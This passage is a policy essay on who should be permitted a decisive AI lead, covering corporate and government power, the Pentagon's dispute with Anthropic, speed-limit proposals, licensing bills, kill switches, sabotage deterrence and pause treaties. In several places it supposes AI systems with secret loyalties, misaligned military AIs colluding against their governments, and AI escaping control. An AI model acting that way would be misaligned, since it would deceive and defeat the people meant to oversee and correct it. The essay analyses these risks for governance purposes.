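| Accountability | Courts, regulators and shareholders can act against it | Voters, courts and legislators can act, unless secrecy keeps them ignorant | Members can object to one another, but voters may not know whom to blame |
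| Force | None of its own | Police and armed forces | Several armed forces under separate commands |
| Competence | Builds the best systems today | Would need the companies' staff | Would need the companies' staff and agreement among members |
| Security | Struggles to keep out hostile states | Can call on its intelligence agencies | Has more people and places to protect |

No holder has a strong claim to decide for the whole world. 80,000 Hours counts over two billion people in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections, so even a coalition of every democracy would leave most people without a vote. The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to a company, a government or a coalition holding the lead. He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. By that standard, a holder with a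 decisive strategic advantage would reduce the freedom of everyone outside the project, however well it behaved.

A company has the weakest claim to rule but also the least ability to do it. No company earns even 1 percent of the world's income, and none has an army. A president commands an army, and AI may remove some of the practical limits on what a president can do with it. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI eliminates those constraints. No president can personally supervise every official, but a president with a loyal AI workforce might come close.

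Companies know the most about building AI, but a government might have more time to do it carefully, as Greenblatt's estimates suggest. A government could therefore be worse at building AI and still produce a safer system if it used the extra time.

### Who is most likely to seize power?

Heads of government may be a bigger danger than company leaders, according to one set of estimates published in late November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. Presidents, prime ministers or dictators play a part in most of that risk. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without a head of government account for only about 8 of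 the 23 percentage points, mainly because their own government can notice the danger and is strong enough to stop them.

These numbers are judgements with wide ranges, based on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. They assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. For someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of failing to control superintelligence, the 23 percent falls to about 18, and that 20 percent is a separate risk. The threshold of 25 people also leaves out some bad outcomes, since a junta of 40 could rule just as harshly.

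The 8 points don't show that a company would be a safer holder than a government, because they also depend on how likely a company is to hold the lead. Suppose, for illustration, that the other 15 points all come from governments that hold the lead. If companies lead in 80 percent of possible futures and governments in the rest, a leading company has a 10 percent chance of taking over and a leading government has a 75 percent chance. If companies lead in only 30 percent, a leading company has a 27 percent chance and a leading government has a 21 percent chance, so the company is more dangerous.

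The low figure for companies also depends on the government watching them and not wanting the power for itself. A head of government who joins forces with a company removes that company's main obstacle.

Dario Amodei has also described AI companies as a source of danger. Fortune (2026) reports that he is deeply uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power has concentrated in the industry. He told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that there was "a certain randomness" to how a few people came to lead it. In a January 2026 essay, he listed AI companies among the actors that might use AI to seize power. He ranked them below governments as a threat because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but still wanted their governance closely scrutinized.

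Amodei's remarks are weak evidence that he can be trusted, because an ambitious chief executive could easily say the same things. The remarks are still useful, because if the leaders of AI companies got their positions partly by luck, holding those positions is no evidence that they are fit to hold much more powerful ones.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. When Anthropic kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, it lost a contract, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a danger to national security.

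Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

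Anthropic's supporters can see this as a company protecting citizens from their own government. It gave up a contract to keep two limits that many Americans would want, and the government tried to punish it. In a government project, the same request might have gone to officials who had to obey it. On that view, the case is a reason to keep AI development outside the government.

The government's supporters can reply that voters elect a president, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. Anthropic trains Claude and can change how it behaves, so an army that relied on Claude would partly depend on Anthropic's leaders. The secretly loyal AI in Cotra's example is an extreme case of this dependence. A government that couldn't discipline a supplier would also be a poor safeguard against a company trying to seize power.

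Both sides have a point, but the government's concern about dependence doesn't justify punishing a company for what it says. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. Congress could decide by law whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance, so that neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary would make the final decision.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is limited evidence about a developer with a large lead. The Pentagon could penalise Anthropic because it could get models of similar quality from other companies. It might have had to accept Anthropic's conditions if Claude had been years ahead. Anthropic couldn't prevent the uses it objected to if a competitor was willing to allow them. The number of developers therefore affects how well the state and a company can restrain each other.

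### One Western project or several?

Some proposals would merge AI development in the United States and allied countries into a single project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. The benefit might be modest, because teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could also slow a race between several companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine one another's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

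The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans down. A large official project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If its purpose was to beat China, politicians might find it hard to approve a pause even when it was well ahead.

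A single project could also be more or less secure than several. There would be fewer systems to defend, and the project could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so hostile states might attack it sooner and harder. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined would have been, spies would have more employees and buildings to target.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one company and would face no competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would probably also become closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. These conditions would make it easier to plant a secret loyalty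 or carry out the kind of coup that *AI-enabled coups* describes.

Rules could reduce this danger. They might require the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a monopoly would sell its models only because of a policy that somebody could reverse, whereas a private company does so because it would otherwise lose business to competitors. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a single project from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power.

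They conclude that it is very unclear whether merging would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. In the earlier test for permitting a lead, halving an accident risk of 8 percent would justify accepting a misuse risk of up to about 9 percent, but halving an accident risk of 50 percent would justify accepting up to 37 percent. Someone much more worried about accidents could agree with the rest of their analysis and still want one project.

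Hadshar and Davidson list several other ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project would be secure enough to keep out China, and governments might fail to regulate a race between companies. Both objections look stronger now than in 2024, because Parrack doubts the companies' security and the White House accord of September 2026 sets no speed limit. Görgen points out that President Trump also signed the accord, and describes it as turning the companies' self-regulation into state policy.

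The Pentagon dispute strengthens the case against a single government-run project. It is a recent example of a government demanding AI without restrictions, and a project run by that government would be less likely to refuse such a demand.

Having several projects wouldn't necessarily prevent an AI takeover. Cotra points out that developers will probably train their systems in broadly similar ways. If the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate against the two governments even if they had different goals. Having several projects therefore protects better against ambitious people than against a shared technical failure.

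Hadshar and Davidson argue that there is room for at least two projects if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of developing it. They are replying to people who think rising training costs make a single project inevitable. They also suggest limiting the leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

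Their most useful conclusion is that a good version of either arrangement would probably be much better than a bad version of the other. For example, one central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with several private companies. Or several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Either design would separate the power to build the most advanced AI from some of the power to use it.

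### If the first project became a world government

A lead might grow so large that these checks stop working. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if an intelligence explosion turned the first AGI project into a de facto world government.

The argument assumes that developers can make AI systems obey them. The project has to decide whom its systems will obey when their written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is its governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate over 99 percent of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. The board could then choose whether to hand power back. The danger is greatest if progress is fast, continues for a long time and needs little help from outsiders.

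The note recommends that the project be government-led, multilateral, democratic and explicitly temporary. It claims only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable, and other considerations could still outweigh them.

#### Government-led

Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would rule the world. Democratic government has a much better record of controlling political power. In any case, the state would probably take over a company that was about to become so powerful, and might do so hastily and without involving allies.

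But a company is also the least likely of the three to become a world government, as the note points out, because its government starts out far stronger and can seize control of it. Putting the government in charge removes that obstacle, which could make a global takeover more likely, though it would probably also make one less harmful.

#### Multilateral

If one member of a coalition became authoritarian, the others could oppose it much more effectively if they held some of the project's chips and model weights. Their votes alone might achieve little if all the chips were in the United States, because the American government could ignore the result. Spreading the weights among several countries would give the other members real power but create more opportunities for theft.

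A coalition also has more power over outsiders. It could include the entire supply chain for advanced chips, which would leave other countries with less bargaining power. Sharing control among more governments protects the members from one another but may leave everyone else more exposed.

#### Democratic

According to the note, a coalition of democracies would be better than a project run by every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

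The note also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving from one ruler to a democracy. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from there to the world's 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. A weakness of this argument is that voters don't control the project directly. Even in a coalition of democracies representing hundreds of millions of people, a few dozen ministers and officials might make the important decisions.

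Members could also stop being democratic. The 31 percent is not negligible, so the coalition would need a way to suspend a member that was no longer a democracy. Suspending a small country would be easy enough, but it is hard to see how the others would suspend the United States.

#### Temporary

People know little about how to design a world government, and would design a better one with more thought and help from advanced AI. A temporary arrangement would let them postpone the decision, as Intelsat's members did. But whoever benefits from the temporary rules may prefer to keep them, and might by then be too powerful for the others to object. Setting a date for new talks does little to protect the others unless the holder of the lead loses something if the talks fail.

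The note would also give each country a fixed share of the votes. AGI might make it possible to create digital citizens or raise children quickly with robots, so under one-person-one-vote a country could gain control by growing its population fastest. One vote per country would be unfair because people in about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as a person in the United States. Fixed shares based on today's populations avoid both problems at first, but could become very unfair as populations change.

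On these arguments, the safest holder changes as the lead grows. While a government can still stop a company, leaving the lead with a strongly regulated company has the advantage of keeping the holder and its overseer separate. If the lead is about to become so large that no government could stop its holder, a company is a bad choice and a single government is risky, so a coalition whose members each control something essential looks safest. But governments would need to set up the coalition before they knew it was necessary.

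### Projects led by middle powers

A coalition wouldn't have to include the United States. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a joint project for "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power but too little to build frontier models alone. They think that without such a project, relying on American or Chinese AI would let the supplier take these countries' data, raise prices or cut off access, while doing without it could leave them behind economically and militarily.

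AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026) reports that Anthropic pulled its top models from foreign markets in June 2026, a withdrawal that The Straits Times attributed to the US government. It makes little difference to customers abroad whether the company or the government decided, since they had no say either way. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, used the occasion to warn Europe against depending on foreign technology, though he has a commercial interest because Cohere sells an alternative.

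Abecassis and colleagues recommend a project with a few shared research centres, costs and benefits divided among the members, and leaders who can act quickly under the governments' oversight. Members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else, so the project might be less likely to hoard its advantage. It would specialise in reliable AI and new research methods, because it couldn't match the American companies' spending.

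The biggest problem for a coalition without the United States is computing power. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000 combined. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, but most of the chips would come from American companies, so Washington could obstruct the project by blocking the sales.

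The cost is also uncertain. The proposal projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster of chips will cost about $21 billion. A group of rich countries could afford those sums. But the proposal also cites a forecast that a cluster will cost hundreds of billions by 2028, which would be much harder for them to afford.

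Talent is a better argument for the project, though weaker than it first appears. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left long ago for American companies, and the project would have to persuade them to return.

A middle-power project is therefore unlikely to hold a large lead, but it could make someone else's lead safer. Its researchers could examine the leader's systems for secret loyalties, and its members would have more influence in negotiations. However, it might also add a competitor to the race, and in most versions of the 2013 race model, more teams meant more danger. The project would help most if it focused on testing and defence.

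So far, countries have taken smaller steps. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful choices. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, Canada prefers to build its own capacity and form coalitions on particular issues rather than pass one comprehensive AI law. Before a Canada-EU summit, Canadian foreign-policy experts called for a "Middle Power Charter". Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wants the charter to include cooperation on AI.

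Companies have gone further. According to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026), Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha signed an agreement in September to merge, subject to regulatory approval, so that they could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The merged company would have roots in two democracies, but that wouldn't give either country's voters control over it.

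### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Many people who dislike the idea of an American lead still prefer it to a Chinese one. China has one ruling party, and its citizens can't vote their leaders out. AI could help the party watch people more closely, enforce loyalty among officials and replace those who might refuse an order. An autocracy overtaking the democracies is one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimates.

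China's leaders might still be good at preventing AI from escaping human control, because a party determined to stay in power has a strong reason to treat such an AI as a rival. The Chinese government is already closely involved with its AI companies, whereas American officials have been reluctant to interfere with theirs. It has also risked slowing AI down by turning away Nvidia's H200 chips to support domestic chipmakers, and by publicising court rulings that protect workers whom AI has replaced.

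These decisions are better evidence of other priorities than of caution about AI. China's chip policy may be an attempt to win a longer race. Officials in authoritarian countries also have reasons to hide bad news, as Soviet officials did after Chernobyl, and an engineer who warned the public about a dangerous model might go to prison. Chinese companies have mostly scored poorly on published measures of safety, though some American companies have too.

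The misuse argument for preferring an American lead is stronger, but it depends on American institutions continuing to work. Elections, courts and a free press can restrain a president today. If a president could use AI to get around them, the United States might keep its democratic constitution but lose most of its practical advantage over China. Even if these checks hold, foreigners have less reason to be reassured, because they can't vote in American elections. In Gallup's worldwide polling, both countries have negative net approval ratings.

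Even if a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one, not every race to prevent it is worthwhile. Suppose that an American lead has a 20 percent chance of ending in dictatorship and a Chinese lead has a 40 percent chance. If racing raises the chance that the Americans win from 80 to 90 percent, it lowers the overall chance of dictatorship from 24 to 22 percent. Racing would then do more harm than good if it added a 3 percent chance of a disastrous accident.

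## Could permission be conditional, and would rivals accept it?

A government could grant permission in stages, letting a developer get slightly ahead, checking how it behaves, and allowing the next step only if the results are good. Drug regulators similarly require small trials before large ones, and can later take a drug off the market. The staged approach suits a developer whose intentions are uncertain, because each stage limits the damage from misjudging it. But it works only while the government can still enforce a refusal.

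### Tools for permitting a lead in stages

The most familiar tool is a licence that would require a developer to pass tests before releasing a model or using it internally. A power to block training would apply earlier, before the dangerous model exists. A limit on how fast capabilities grow would cover a developer whose models pass every test but improve too quickly for the testers to keep up.

Governments may also want to stop a system that is already running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of any system it considered capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit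 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* explains, but the developer would still carry out the shutdown.

Control over chips doesn't rely on the developer's cooperation in the same way, since a company can't train a large model on chips it doesn't have. But it does rely on the government's resolve, as the recent American record shows. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, were to get 225,000 of them.

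That is almost four times the 231,000 H100 equivalents that Abecassis and colleagues estimated for China in October 2025, although some of the approved chips may be less powerful than an H100. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Even so, the government nearly gave up much of the American advantage in computing power through ordinary licensing decisions.

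### Amodei's speed limit

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit embedded evaluators and that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together. He also proposed that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

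*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns this into an outline for a law with five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Under the first of these limits, a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. The government could also block training it considered too risky.

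Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei says the wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

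The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Claude would go through six more generations between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days in total, whereas the proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures overstate the delay, because the company's researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

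A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If each generation takes a year anyway, the wait has little effect. But if each model is needed to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however capable the models become, while a 14-day wait allows 26. Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger" carefully. A company could train ten models, each only slightly better than the last, and never trigger the wait unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had gone through it.

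Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait. They are about seven months behind on average, so a law that delayed American companies by a year or more could use up the American lead unless chip controls also slowed them or China accepted the same limit. This is presumably why Amodei's plan includes both export controls and talks with China.

### Is it regulatory capture?

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, which is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have generally had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some people who want much stricter rules are suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic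 and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the man asking everyone to slow down runs the company that is winning.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a company worth over a trillion dollars very little, but they might discourage a small competitor. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But the waiting period falls hardest on whoever has the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought the rules would help the company, or that a 14-day wait was too short to matter.

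Amodei's theory also gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead. He argues that a responsible company can pull the whole industry towards better practices, and that this works best when the company is in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The theory may be true, but any leader that considered itself responsible could use it to justify keeping its lead.

A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still be a good rule, so the motive matters less than who would set the thresholds and judge the results. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), more than a dozen advocacy groups asked that the government, not the companies, set binding standards, and that independent auditors examine models before companies deploy them, even internally. If Congress did this, Anthropic's interest in the outcome would be much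 less of a worry.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The new regulator, without binding federal safety standards | The new regulator, which must approve a model before release | The new regulator sets standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |
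| On what evidence | Tests by independent verification organisations | Tests by independent verification organisations | Tests by government evaluators inside the company, before internal use or release |
| How the government says no | It blocks a dangerous model | It withholds approval | It blocks the release or issues an emergency order to halt |

The bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. MONITOR keeps a model unreleased until officials approve it, while FRONTIER lets a company go ahead unless officials step in. MONITOR's default is safer with a fast-moving developer, because officials who are confused, busy or outnumbered will often do nothing. But it also gives officials more power to delay a harmless product or favour a friendly company.

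MONITOR's licence applies to release, so it may not cover a developer that keeps its best model in-house. SAFE AI does cover such a developer, and it would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research, which is the most likely source of a runaway lead. No other bill addresses this directly.

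The original FRONTIER Act was easier on companies. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it was meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. None of the current bills would override stronger state laws, so a company that satisfied federal officials might still have to satisfy California. SAFE AI's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

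SAFE AI's biggest weakness is timing. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole dangerous period in Gan's model. Amodei also describes political institutions as very slow to act in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

All three bills have another weakness, which is that the commerce secretary works for the president. In nonplus's estimates, the two most likely routes to extreme power include an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. A president who wanted that could have the secretary approve the partner's models and block everyone else's, so the licensing system would protect the partner's lead. Congress could reduce the danger by also letting a court, or an independent panel with its own access to the tests, revoke permission. SAFE AI would at least make developers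 liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which may let victims act when officials won't.

The bills' prospects have improved. Democrats won both houses in November, and will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. But Trump would have to sign any bill or Congress would have to override his veto, and SAFE AI has one Republican backer.

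### When revocation stops working

A developer has a selfish reason to obey an order to stop if the expected penalty for disobeying is larger than the gain. Suppose that early on, the developer could gain 10 units by ignoring the order, and the government would have an 80 percent chance of imposing a penalty of 50. The expected penalty is 40, so the developer obeys. Later, its AI is so capable that it could gain 100, and the government has only a 20 percent chance of imposing the same penalty. The expected penalty is now 10, so the developer no longer has a selfish reason to obey, even though the law hasn't changed.

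Officials therefore have to act while they are still stronger than the developer, and early enough to allow for their own delays. If they need two months to notice a violation, one to confirm it and two to win in court, they have to start at least five months before the developer could resist. At ten times today's speed of research, five months would bring as much progress as about four years do now. The order would therefore have to concern a system that still looked fairly harmless, and the company's lawyers would argue this in court.

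The government may also come to need the developer too much to stop it. If the leader's AI were the only one good enough to protect the country's networks from attack, switching it off would leave them exposed. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic in 2026 because it had other suppliers. A government that wants to be able to revoke permission should keep a second supplier good enough to take over, even if this means slowing the leader down.

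Making permission expire unless renewed would help more than giving officials a stronger power to cancel it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) considers chips that need a periodically renewed licence to operate. A developer that defied the government would gradually lose its computing power without anyone having to raid a data centre. Several bodies could each hold part of the key needed for renewal, so a president and a chief executive couldn't renew the licence without the others' agreement.

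The chips would need this lock before the developer bought them. The developer might also hack the lock, or use its AI to design and make chips without one. But it would have to prepare for either, and outsiders might notice.

### Would a rival state sabotage the leader?

A domestic licence does nothing to protect other countries, which could try to stop a project themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage any project that came close to AI dominance. The project could dominate its rivals if it kept control of its AI, and the AI could destroy them if it didn't. Because rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, a leading developer couldn't reassure them just by showing that it knew how to build safe AI.

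Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states, knowing this, will not make an all-out bid for dominance. They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks by mistake.

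Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, replies in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is poor. Everybody would recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually and mostly out of sight, so a rival may not know when to act. Sabotage might also set a project back only briefly, especially if the developer keeps copies of its models in several places. A state that bombed an American data centre would risk a nuclear war to prevent something that might never happen.

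By a rough calculation, some of these threats seem more credible than others. Suppose a rival values its independence at 100 units and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader would end it. An attack with a 30 percent chance of stopping the project is then worth 6 units to the rival. If bombing carries a 10 percent chance of a war in which the rival would also lose 100 units, its expected loss is 10 units, so the rival wouldn't bomb. A covert cyberattack with an expected loss of 1 unit would still be worthwhile. If the rival raised its estimate of the danger to 60 percent, an attack would be worth 18 units, which is enough to justify even bombing.

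So the critics are probably right about open attacks under most conditions and too dismissive of covert ones. The calculation also shows that reassurance matters, because whether a given leader's lead provokes a war may depend on whether its rivals put the danger at 20 percent or 60. Their estimate could rise quickly in a crisis, when they have the least time to check it.

### The Manhattan Trap

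Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the argument against racing further. The usual argument for the United States racing is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts this premise, and assumes that states understand it and act rationally, but argues that it makes a race extremely dangerous for three reasons.

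The more power the winner of the race would gain, the more a losing state has to fear, and the more likely it is to start a war before it loses. A technology powerful enough to defeat a great power would also be disastrous if it escaped control, and racing leaves less time to prevent that. Finally, whoever ran the winning project could overpower their own country's democratic institutions as easily as they could a foreign army, so its citizens could lose the freedoms the race was meant to protect.

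Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would too, and races only out of fear that the other will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a state gets 3 units if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from holding back and p + 1 from racing, so it should hold back if p is above one half.

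The purpose of inspections is then to raise p. But the result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 2.8, the state would need to be 83 percent sure that its rival would hold back. Above 3, trust would no longer be enough, and an agreement would need penalties. A government that thinks AI is easy to control and that its rivals won't attack may well put the value above 3. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first, so he could accept the logic of *The Manhattan Trap* but reject its conclusion.

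The argument is also aimed at people who expect a lead to bring a decisive advantage. It doesn't apply to someone who expects only ordinary commercial and military benefits, but that person has less reason to race.

### What an enemy could check

China's government would judge the friendliness factors very differently from Britain's or Canada's. An ally already has some trust in American institutions and mainly wants to know whether the developer will respect them, while an adversary fears both the developer and those institutions.

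| Factor | What an ally could take from it | What an adversary could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A promise to benefit everyone probably includes allies | Little, since it can't enforce the promise |
| Leaders' character | Some comfort from long acquaintance | Little, since a new president or chief executive may be hostile |
| Company governance | Directors and courts can stop a rogue chief executive | Nothing if the government itself orders an attack |
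| Outside checks | It may be able to send its own experts | Useful evidence, if the leader lets its inspectors in |
| Whom the AI obeys | The AI may refuse to help with a coup | The AI may still help a lawful government fight a war |
| Who holds the lead | It may get a vote in a coalition | A coalition is a stronger opponent than one country |

Some of these features could alarm an adversary. Embedded government evaluators would make an American company safer for Americans, but Chinese officials might take them as a sign that the US government was taking over the company. A developer whose AI reliably obeyed legitimate authority would also be a better supplier for the Pentagon, which could worry those officials too.

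Physical limits are the most likely to persuade both. An inspector can count chips, measure the power a data centre uses and perhaps confirm that nobody is running a very large training job, all without judging the leader's character. Another example is Patell and Guest's host-country idea, in which the leader keeps many of its chips where it can't easily protect them. These measures reassure an enemy by reducing what the leader can do, which also makes the lead smaller.

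A waiting period is harder to verify than a chip count. To check Anthropic's 14 days, an inspector would need to know which model each researcher used and for what, and could learn valuable secrets. The inspections proposed in the Baruch Plan raised the same problem. An AI program that both sides agreed on could examine the records and report only whether anyone had broken the rule, but both sides would have to trust the program and know that the records were complete.

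The United States and China have at least made a start. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't show whether a government intends to dominate the other.

### The case for permitting nobody

If a lead large enough to dominate the world can't be revoked, and no evidence about its holder would convince an enemy, perhaps nobody should be allowed to have one. Permitting such a lead means betting on the character of people who have never held that much power, and the competition to lead may favour people who shouldn't be trusted with it. A mistake might be permanent, and most of the people who would bear the consequences have no vote on the decision.

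Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 isn't enough: "You need to stop the car!" A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

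In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, drafted a treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. They would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and restrict research that could make training much more efficient. Because nobody would be allowed to build the dangerous systems, members would need to trust the inspections but not each other's intentions.

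Refusing everyone a lead has drawbacks too. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because of what AI could do for medicine and poverty. People would die of diseases that a faster programme might have cured. The inspectors enforcing a pause would need access to every modest cluster of chips on Earth, which would give them considerable power. A failed pause could also leave the lead with whichever state cheated most successfully, and probably nobody would have chosen that state to lead. If governments refused a lead without agreeing on a pause, they would get a close race and the accidents that come with it.

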